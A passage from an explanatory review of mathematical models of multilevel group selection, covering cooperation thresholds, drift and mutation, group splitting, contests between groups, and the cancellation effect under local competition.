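The last factor is the ratio K that determined how many neighbours a graph needs before it lowers λ*. In a finite group, cooperators must pass through every composition, so a lone cooperator's disadvantage, c, matters as much as a lone defector's advantage, c − d. Of the two, only the defector's advantage appears in λ*. The difference is clearest in stag hunts. If d lies between c and 2c, any positive λ can sustain cooperation in infinitely large groups, provided that some groups start above the dividing line. In the finite model, W* is still positive because a lone cooperator has to get its group past that line by chance, but it is only 0.023 for 50 groups of ten with b = 1.5, c = 1 and d = 1.5.

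### What chance does to the starting conditions

Without mutation, every finite population eventually consists of a single type. Luo and Mattingly (2015) point out in *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales* that the steady mix of groups found above λ* therefore cannot last forever in such a population. They expect it to last a long time, and longer with more or larger groups, but they only sketch the argument.

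They also describe a population in which cooperators become a large majority before they disappear. Suppose b = 1.5, c = 1 and λ = 2, and 99.9% of groups contain only defectors. In the other 0.1%, one member in a million defects. No group is closer to full cooperation than that, so θ is infinite and cooperation must disappear. But first the few cooperative groups take over almost the entire population. The share of cooperators rises from 0.1% to about 94% after 10.5 units of time, then falls to 0.2% by 20.

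Luo and Mattingly take a second limit to study the effect of chance within groups. The number of groups, m, and their size, n, again grow without bound, but now in a fixed proportion to each other, while individual selection weakens in proportion to 1/n and group selection in proportion to 1/m. Random drift then remains as important as selection. The limit is a Fleming–Viot process, in which the whole distribution of groups changes at random, rather than a deterministic equation. They prove convergence to this process but do not derive a threshold for it.

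The equation for a single group in this limit shows why θ loses its importance. If S is group size times the defectors' selective advantage, a group that starts with a share x of cooperators ends up with no defectors with probability

(e^(Sx) − 1)/(e^S − 1).

In a group of 500 with an advantage of 0.01, S is 5, and a group that starts with half cooperators has a 7.6% chance of becoming all cooperators. In a group of 5,000, S is 50, and the chance is about one in 70 billion. Moderately small groups therefore keep becoming free of defectors, while a very large group is almost never free of them unless it started that way.

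Suppose there are infinitely many groups of 500. Even if none starts with more than 99% cooperators, some soon lose their last defector by chance. In a donation game, these all-cooperator groups then take over for any positive λ, just as groups that start without defectors do in the original model, so drift alone removes the threshold.

Mutation on its own has the opposite effect. If groups are again infinitely large, with c = 1, and cooperators turn into defectors at a rate of 0.0001 per unit of time, an all-cooperator group falls to half cooperators after about 9.2 units. Every other group falls sooner. After that, no group has a majority of cooperators, and among-group selection cannot restore one, however strong it is. If defectors also mutate back, all groups settle at the same low level of cooperation.

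With drift and two-way mutation, a group of any composition can turn into a group of any other. A population with very many finite groups then approaches the same long-run mix from every starting distribution. Cooperators never disappear, and their share changes smoothly with λ instead of becoming positive at a sharp threshold. Ogura and Shimakura studied models of this kind with migration, mutation and drift. Velleret's *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* focuses on drift and gives conditions under which the effect of the starting distribution decays exponentially.

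So λ* depends on θ only in very large groups without mutation. For other populations, λ* is at best a guide to what happens before mutation or drift changes the most cooperative groups.

The shadow of lower-level selection also depends on groups being infinitely large. In the game with b = 2.5, c = 1 and d = −1, an infinitely large group moves steadily away from the best mix of 75% cooperators. A group of 20 keeps its composition until a birth changes it, and such births happen at a limited rate. If groups copy themselves fast enough, those with a good mix can multiply before they change, and the average payoff can stay above that of an all-cooperator group. Λw_G = 100 is enough in this game. Few real populations could come near this value, since a payoff difference of one unit would have to change a group's copying rate by 100 times the birth rate per individual.

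### Splitting as a source of variation

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, the differences among groups come from chance births and deaths inside them, since almost every group has only one type when it splits. Simon, Ispolatov and Doebeli argued in 2024 that splitting is another important source of these differences, which most models leave out by letting groups clone themselves. Their model includes a parameter for how much the offspring groups differ, and they concluded that splitting can make among-group selection considerably more effective.

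If a group of ten with one defector splits into two groups of five, one of the new groups must be free of defectors. With two defectors, this happens in 44% of random splits, when both defectors end up in the same new group. A group that copied itself would instead pass on its defectors every time, and its descendants would go on losing cooperators.

Random splitting makes groups differ more in their share of cooperators, and among-group selection can then favour the groups with more of them. Splitting does not raise the overall share by itself, because the two offspring groups together have the same members as the parent. If a group of 20 with ten cooperators splits at random into two groups of ten, one of the new groups has at least seven cooperators in about 18% of cases. If a group of 2,000 with the same share of cooperators splits in half, the offspring typically differ from the parent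 by only about one percentage point. Random splitting therefore matters mainly for small groups, or for large ones that break into small pieces.

Members need not separate at random, however. If relatives or friends leave together, even a large group can produce daughter groups with very different shares of cooperators. In the extreme case, all the cooperators leave together and form a group of their own in a single split. A cell colony that breaks along family lines may come closer to this than a herd that scatters. Testing whether among-group selection could work in a species therefore requires measuring how its groups divide as well as how often. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* combines splitting with extinction and with games between neighbouring groups.

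### Groups that fight

In the models so far, a successful group replaces another group chosen at random, regardless of that group's composition. In conflicts between human groups, the outcome often depends on both sides. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2025) models such contests for very large groups. Each group meets random opponents at rate Λ. A group with a share x of cooperators defeats one with a share y with probability ρ(x, y), and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.

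Within-group selection works as before. The relative strength λ is now Λ/w_I, so it measures only how often groups fight, while ρ includes how strongly payoffs affect the outcome.

For a prisoner's dilemma, Alexiou and Cooney's conjectured threshold is

λ* = θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / [ρ(1, 0) − ρ(0, 1)].

The numerator is the same as in the original formula. The denominator is now the probability that an all-cooperator group beats an all-defector group minus the probability that it loses, instead of the difference in their payoffs.

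The new model sometimes reduces to the old one. In simulations of cultural evolution, Boyd and coauthors used ρ(x, y) = 1/2 + (x − y)/2, so that the chance of victory depends on the difference in the share of cooperators. Whenever the effects of the two groups separate like this, a group's expected success depends only on its own composition and a population average, and the earlier proofs apply. Under Boyd and coauthors' rule, all-cooperator groups always beat all-defector groups, and the threshold for the donation game is θc. The threshold doesn't depend on the benefit b, because a group's chance of winning depends on its share of cooperators and not on its payoff.

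Alexiou and Cooney's main example does not separate. It is a group version of the Fermi rule,

ρ(x, y) = ½{1 + tanh(s[G(x) − G(y)])},

where s is the sensitivity of contests to payoffs. For the donation game, the conjectured threshold becomes θc/tanh[s(b − c)]. With c = 1 and θ = 2, it takes the following values.

| Sensitivity, s | All-cooperator group wins, b = 1.5 | λ*, b = 1.5 | All-cooperator group wins, b = 3 | λ*, b = 3 |
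|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 40.0 | 60% | 10.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.3 | 98% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.0 | nearly always | 2.0 |

The threshold never falls below 2 in this example, however large the benefit b. When groups instead copy themselves at rates that depend on payoffs, λ* falls towards zero as b grows, because groups with higher payoffs multiply faster. A group that fights can at most win every contest, so in a donation game groups must fight at a rate above θc × w_I to sustain cooperation, however large b is. With w_I = 0.01, this means more than one contest for every 50 births per individual.

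Because of this limit, the objection about slow group events is stronger for contests than for the original model, where a large effect of payoffs on group reproduction could make up for rare group events. In contests, a larger effect stops helping once all-cooperator groups nearly always win.

Under some rules, even a tiny payoff difference decides which group wins. In the Tullock contest function, which economists use for competition over a prize, a group's chance of winning depends on how far its payoff exceeds the lowest possible one. An all-defector group in a donation game earns exactly that minimum, so it loses to any group that has cooperators. The conjectured formula then gives θc even when b barely exceeds c. But this rule is not smooth when both groups are close to the minimum, so it falls outside the assumptions of Alexiou and Cooney's theorems.

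### What is proved about contests and what is not

Cooney and Mori's method for the original model starts from groups that multiply but never die. It does not simplify the contest model in the same way, because how fast a group multiplies there depends on which opponents it meets. Alexiou and Cooney instead prove that the contest model's equation has a unique solution, and that within-group selection and contests together do not change the exponents of the tail near full cooperation.

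They also prove that cooperation disappears if

λ < θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / max[ρ(x, y) − ρ(y, x)],

where the maximum is over all pairs of groups. In a donation game under the Fermi rule, no contest is more one-sided than the one between all cooperators and all defectors. The proved bound then equals the conjectured threshold, so extinction below it is certain. In games where a mixed group does best, a gap remains. With b = 2.5, c = 1, d = −1, θ = 2 and s = 1, the proof guarantees extinction for λ below 7.8, while the conjectured threshold is 8.7.

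Survival above the threshold is still a conjecture. Alexiou and Cooney show what a steady distribution with cooperators would have to look like if it existed. Groups drawn from it would beat an all-cooperator group with an average probability of

½ − θ[π_D(1) − π_C(1)]/(2λ).

Setting this equal to the probability that an all-defector group beats an all-cooperator group gives the threshold formula. This step doesn't establish that the steady distribution exists or that populations approach it. The evidence for that comes from numerical solutions that start with a flat distribution of groups (θ = 1). Alexiou and Cooney report that these solutions agree well with the formula.

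The average probability of victory approaches one half as λ grows, but never exceeds it. However much groups fight, the steady population would be no better at contests than all-cooperator groups, even in games where mixed groups would beat them. The shadow of lower-level selection therefore seems to extend to contests between very large groups.

For hawk-dove games, Alexiou and Cooney conjecture that the same formula holds, with groups at the stable mix replacing all-defector groups. Stag hunts are the only case with a full result in favour of cooperation. In these games, any positive rate of contests leads to full cooperation for a wide range of starting distributions, as long as some groups begin above the dividing line.

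### Are the required values realistic?

A formula for the threshold does little to explain altruism if real populations never reach the threshold. Fog (2026), in *Simulation of group selection models*, simulated a range of older proposals with fewer simplifying assumptions than earlier quantitative studies. These proposals include island models, in which altruistic groups send out more migrants or are less likely to die out, and models with conformity, punishment of egoists or exclusion of outsiders. Fog also simulated the haystack model, which goes back to Maynard Smith. In this model, a few founders start each group, their descendants breed there for some generations, and then all the groups mix. Fog ran each model with many parameter sets to map where altruism takes over, where egoism does and where both persist.

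Fog also introduced a model with floating territories, in which groups can take land from neighboring groups. In one simulation, groups containing only altruists spread over many generations. Egoists reappeared through mutation and drift, but surrounding altruist groups eliminated them, a recovery that a model without drift cannot produce.

The simulation worked only because Fog chose unrealistic parameter values to make the mechanism visible. In *Behind the Paper*, an accompanying article, Fog judges the territorial model more realistic and more effective than its predecessors, but still too weak to explain human warfare or altruism under realistic conditions. That conclusion depends on which values are realistic for early human groups, and estimates of migration and of how often groups destroyed one another are uncertain. It is consistent with the threshold formulas, which give the strength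 of among-group selection needed to sustain cooperation but not its actual strength.

*The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that group-selection models, including Traulsen and Nowak's, have usually let every group compete equally with every other, whereas groups with territories compete mainly with their neighbours.

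## When groups compete mainly with their neighbours

If groups spread mainly to nearby places, cooperative groups end up beside other cooperative groups. When they then compete with their neighbours, their rivals are also hard to beat, and many of their victories do not increase cooperation. For example, when a group with 90% cooperators replaces another such group, the overall proportion of cooperators stays the same, however high the winner's payoff.

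Biologists first described this problem among individuals, a discovery Akdeniz and van Veelen credit to Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin (1992) and Taylor (1992). If offspring stay close to their parents, individuals mostly help relatives, but the help also makes those relatives stronger competitors for the same places. When individuals help and compete over the same distance, no benefit is large enough to make costly cooperation spread. This is the cancellation effect, and it is why cooperators always lose under birth-death updating in a single population on a graph. *The cancellation effect at the group level* shows that a weaker form of the effect operates among groups.

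### A ring of groups

Akdeniz and van Veelen place m groups of n members each on a ring. At every step, either an individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random member of its own group, a group copies itself, or two individuals from adjacent groups swap places. Cooperating lowers an individual's chance of reproducing within its group in proportion to a cost c. A group's chance of copying itself rises in proportion to b times its share of cooperators. Because c acts only within groups and b only among them, cooperation can spread even if b is smaller than c. For the same reason, the ratios below are not comparable with the thresholds in earlier sections.

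The model has two rules for which group a new copy replaces. Under local competition, the copy replaces one of the two groups next to its parent. Under global competition, every group is equally likely to die, and the groups between the parent and the dead group move over one place to make room. Both rules include a small chance, 1/m, that the copy replaces its own parent. Cooperation raises a group's chance of copying itself by the same amount under both rules, so they differ only in which group is replaced.

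Let R be the relatedness between members of the same group, and R′ the average relatedness between a group's members and those of the group that its copy replaces. Relatedness here is relative to the whole population: 1 means identical, and 0 means no more alike than two random individuals. As before, Λ is how often groups copy themselves relative to how often individuals reproduce. Under weak selection, the published condition for cooperation to spread can be written as

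b/c > (1 − R)/[Λ(R − R′)].

R′ is zero by definition when competition is global. When competition is local, R′ nearly equals the relatedness between adjacent groups, and subtracting it accounts for the cancellation effect.

In an example with 50 groups of ten, Λ = 1, and swaps making up 10% of all events, the published formulas give R = 0.68 under global competition, so b/c must exceed 0.48. Local competition raises R to 0.81, which by itself would help cooperators, but members of adjacent groups then have a relatedness R′ of 0.71. R − R′ is therefore only about 0.1, and b/c must exceed 1.98.

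The size of the gap depends on migration. The next table gives the required b/c for the same groups, again with Λ = 1.

| Share of events that are swaps | Global competition | Local competition |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| Almost all | 9.2 | 9.2 |

When swaps are very rare, almost every group has only one type, and groups of the same type form unbroken stretches of the ring. Copying within a stretch changes nothing, so under local competition only copying at the borders matters. A cooperative group at a border is still more likely to replace its defecting neighbour than to be replaced by it, by the same ratio as under global competition. The takeover is slower, but, as with rare splitting, the delay doesn't hurt cooperation while every group has only one type. When swaps are moderately frequent, the delay does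 hurt cooperation, because defectors keep entering cooperative groups. When nearly all events are swaps, adjacent groups are no more alike than distant ones, so it makes no difference which group a copy replaces.

Having more groups makes cooperation much easier when every group competes with every other, but helps far less when groups compete only with their neighbours. With 10% swaps and ten groups of ten, the required ratio is 2.0 under global competition and 2.9 under local competition. As the number of groups grows without limit, the global ratio falls to zero, while the local ratio levels off at 1.77.

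With two or three groups, the rules are equivalent, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the local threshold is higher whenever there are more than three. Their simulations with stronger selection show a similar gap.

Local competition thus acts somewhat like a lower relative selection strength, λ, because it weakens among-group selection without reversing it. But we cannot simply put a smaller λ into the formula for λ*, because the equation behind that formula does not include the groups' locations. Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that the methods for infinitely many groups would extend straightforwardly to a ring.

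### What field estimates leave out

Researchers who want to know whether group selection could favour cooperation in a real population often measure F_ST. This is the share of the variation in a population that lies between groups instead of within them, and it is the empirical counterpart of R. They then use the condition

(gain to the group)/(cost to the individual) > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST.

The gain is how much a group's average fitness rises with its share of cooperators. If F_ST is 0.1, for example, the gain must be more than nine times the cost.

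This condition has no term for R′, so it assumes global competition. In the example with local competition and 10% swaps, a researcher who correctly measured within-group relatedness as 0.81 would calculate a threshold of about 0.24, but the true threshold is 1.98, about eight times as high. The error makes conditions look better for cooperation than they are. It would often be smaller than in this example, because a ring on which groups replace only adjacent groups is an extreme case.

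Measuring the gain directly introduces a different bias. Cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours, which compete strongly and so lower the groups' fitness. A statistical model that includes only a group's own cooperators will therefore underestimate how much they help it. This makes cooperation look less favoured, which could partly offset the first bias, but Akdeniz and van Veelen note that most studies estimate only F_ST.

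Their remedy is to include the make-up of neighbouring groups in the statistical model and to measure relatedness between neighbours. This will be hard because separating the two effects requires cooperative groups with uncooperative neighbours, which are scarce in populations where the cancellation effect is strong.

It is uncertain how local competition between groups is. As examples of local competition, Akdeniz and van Veelen cite feuds among the Shilluk and warfare among the Enga and the Asabano of New Guinea. Shilluk settlements lie in a line along the west bank of the Nile and mostly fight their direct neighbours. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect examples of global competition to be much harder to find. That seems right for armed conflict, which is the only kind of competition in their examples. But communities could also copy the customs of a successful community far away, which would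 make competition less local.

### Groups that play against each other

In that model, cooperators make their group more successful. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (June 2026), by Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, makes the less favourable assumption that groups play a prisoner's dilemma with one another, so cooperation puts the group at a disadvantage as well as the individual.

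The game is continuous. A player chooses a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, pays c times its own level and receives b times its partner's. Individuals play with everyone in their group, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring. Each group also plays with the two groups next to it on a ring, and its level is the average of its members' levels. Its payoff is therefore

b × (average level of its two neighbours) − c × (its own level).

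If groups played with random partners from the whole population, they would all receive the same benefit on average, and the least cooperative groups would earn the most. Selection would then act against cooperation both within and among groups.

The main simulations use b = 2.5, c = 1 and 1,000 groups of about 100 members, with an initial average cooperation level of about one half. Each individual has around 1,000 offspring for every group event that its group initiates, so group events are rare, but selection within groups is weak enough to compensate. At the weakest non-zero setting for this selection, the ratio of full cooperators to full defectors in a group falls by about 10% between one event the group initiates and the next.

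In every group event, one group dies and an adjacent group splits in two. One half stays in place and the other takes over the empty site. The simulations choose the first group from the whole ring, either at random or with a preference based on payoff, and the second from the first group's two neighbours.

| First group, chosen from the whole ring | Second group, chosen from its two neighbours | Cooperation |
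|---|---|---|
| Splits; higher payoffs favoured | Dies; chosen at random | lost |
| Splits; random or higher payoffs favoured | Dies; the one with the lower payoff | can persist |
| Dies; lower payoffs favoured | Splits; chosen at random | lost |
| Dies; random or lower payoffs favoured | Splits; the one with the higher payoff | can persist |

Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli conclude that cooperation requires local selection, the choice between neighbours by payoff, but not global selection. Under the first rule in the table, cooperation disappears even without selection inside groups, and it disappears faster when the preference for high payoffs is stronger.

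To see why, suppose for simplicity that every group is either fully cooperative or fully defecting, and that a long stretch of cooperative groups borders a long stretch of defecting ones.

| Group | Payoff with b = 2.5 and c = 1 |
|---|---|
| Cooperative, away from the border | 1.5 |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.25 |
| Defecting, at the border | 1.25 |
| Defecting, away from the border | 0 |

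A group that splits replaces the neighbour with the lower payoff. The cooperative group at the border has a cooperative neighbour earning 1.5 and a defecting neighbour earning 1.25, so if it splits, it replaces the defecting group and cooperation advances. The defecting group at the border has a cooperative neighbour earning 0.25 and a defecting neighbour earning 0, so if it splits, it replaces another defecting group and nothing changes. The border can therefore move only towards the defectors. The result is the same if a group at the border dies and the neighbour with the higher payoff fills its place.

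When the second group is chosen at random, either border group can replace the other. The defecting group earns 1.25 and the cooperating group earns 0.25, so if selection favours high payoffs at all, the defecting group splits more often and cooperation retreats.

In this simplified case, cooperation advances only if b is greater than 2c. This matches the rule b/c > k for individuals under death-birth updating, with k = 2, because the two groups being compared, like the individuals, are not each other's neighbours.

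The example also suggests why global selection can harm cooperation. Cooperation advances when the cooperative group at the border splits or the defecting group at the border dies. But the cooperative group has a low payoff and the defecting group a high one, so selecting by payoff from the whole ring makes both events rarer. In simulations where the group chosen first dies, cooperation is indeed highest when that group is chosen at random. In simulations where the group chosen first splits, random choice is best only if selection inside groups is weak or absent, or if splitting is very uneven. Otherwise a moderate preference for groups with high payoffs works best.

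Cooperation was somewhat higher when the splitting group was chosen before the dying group than when the order was reversed. In a test with b = 4.5 and c = 1 on a 50 by 50 square lattice of groups, each with four neighbours, average cooperation settled at 0.59, or at 0.51 when selection within groups was twice as strong. Groups in these runs split far more unevenly than they would if each member chose a side by coin toss. Uneven splitting strengthens among-group selection, as it does in well-mixed populations of groups, so both figures come from conditions that favour cooperation.

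The simulations varied the strength of global selection, but the choice between neighbours was either random or always favoured the stronger one. They therefore show that some local selection is necessary, but not how much. In real contests the stronger neighbour sometimes loses, and cooperation might not survive if this happened often.

### Groups linked only by migrants

Structure among groups can also fail to help cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023) place a well-mixed subpopulation at each point of a graph. Individuals play the donation game within their subpopulation and migrate along the lines of the graph at fixed rates. Subpopulations do not reproduce or replace one another as whole units.

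If migration is rare, one type takes over each subpopulation before the next migrant arrives. A lone cooperator's descendants must first take over its own subpopulation and then the others one after another, each time starting from a single migrant. Defectors have the advantage in each of these contests.

On any graph where each subpopulation receives as many migrants as it sends out, the chance that a lone cooperator takes over D subpopulations of N members is, under weak selection,

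1/(ND) − (w/2N)[b + c(N − 1)],

where w is the strength of selection. The first term is a neutral mutant's chance, and the second is always a loss. With five subpopulations of 18, b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.001, the cooperator's chance is about 5% below the neutral one. Raising b to 20 makes it about 9% lower. A larger benefit hurts the cooperator because, as in Traulsen and Nowak's groups, it cannot receive its own help.

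The shape of the graph does not matter as long as migration is balanced in this way, so a ring, a square lattice and a graph that links every pair of subpopulations all give the same result. Unbalanced migration can change the size of the loss but does not turn it into a gain. If one central subpopulation exchanges migrants with four outer ones, the cooperator's chance is 3% below neutral when outward migration is four times as strong as inward migration, and 6% below when it is a quarter as strong. The graph changes the effect of any disadvantage in this way, not just one that comes from cooperation.

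Moawad and colleagues attribute the result to a separation of scales, in which individuals cooperate inside subpopulations and the graph matters only between them. They also assume soft selection, so a subpopulation's average fitness does not affect how many migrants it sends out. In one version of their model, subpopulations grow and sampling then cuts them back to a fixed size. A cooperative subpopulation may grow much larger than the others, but this does not increase its share of the next generation. In terms of the two-level model, payoffs do not affect group events, so there is no among-group selection and λ is zero.

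Under hard selection, more productive subpopulations contribute more to the next generation. Suppose two subpopulations start at the same size, one with 90% cooperators and the other with 10%. If the share of cooperators falls by two percentage points in each, but the first grows to three times the size of the second, the overall share rises from 50% to 68%. Moawad and colleagues suggest studying hard selection on graphs in future work. Their results show that structure alone does not favour cooperation when a group's success cannot spread, but they do not show that cooperation would win on every graph if that success could spread.

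### Who gets the benefit

The three models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how groups affect one another.

| | Groups that copy themselves on a ring | Groups that play each other | Subpopulations linked by migrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who competes | a group and its neighbours | a group's two neighbours, with each other | individuals inside each subpopulation |
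| Do groups play a game? | no | yes, with adjacent groups | no |
| Who gains from a group's cooperation | the group itself | its neighbours | its own members, but the subpopulation sends out no more migrants |
| How success spreads | a copy replaces an adjacent group | half of a split group replaces an adjacent group | it does not spread |
| Effect of local structure | hinders cooperation | can rescue cooperation | does not favour cooperation |

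Locality can matter for among-group selection only if a group's payoff affects whether the group spreads or dies, and in the third model it does not. In the other two models, the effect of locality depends on who is assumed to gain from a group's cooperation.

If cooperation benefits the group itself, the group has an advantage over any less cooperative group, wherever that group is. Local competition removes much of the advantage it would have under global competition, because its nearest rivals have nearly as many cooperators.

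If cooperation benefits neighbouring groups instead, cooperative groups have no advantage in a well-mixed population of groups, so local competition has no advantage to cancel. Cooperative groups placed next to one another receive each other's help, which is enough to sustain cooperation if the groups that then compete do not help each other directly. The two neighbours of a group that splits or dies are an example.

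The rule for replacing groups is therefore crucial in the second model but would hardly matter in the first. If a random group on Akdeniz and van Veelen's ring died and its two neighbours competed for the empty place, with chances proportional to their payoffs, the same method gives a required b/c of about 2.1 for 50 groups of ten with 10% swaps. The required ratio is 1.98 under the model's own local rule and 0.48 under global competition. Death-birth updating can rescue cooperation between neighbours, but it does not restore the advantage that groups lose when they compete with similar groups.

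Real cooperation may benefit both the group and its neighbours. Villagers who maintain a flood barrier protect their own fields and perhaps those of the next village, while villagers who fight in a raid help only their own side. Local competition should be a greater obstacle to raiding than to maintaining the barrier, at least if the first model applies. The outcome for the barrier would depend on how much of the benefit reaches the neighbours and on which groups then compete. None of the three models includes cooperation that benefits both the group and its neighbours.
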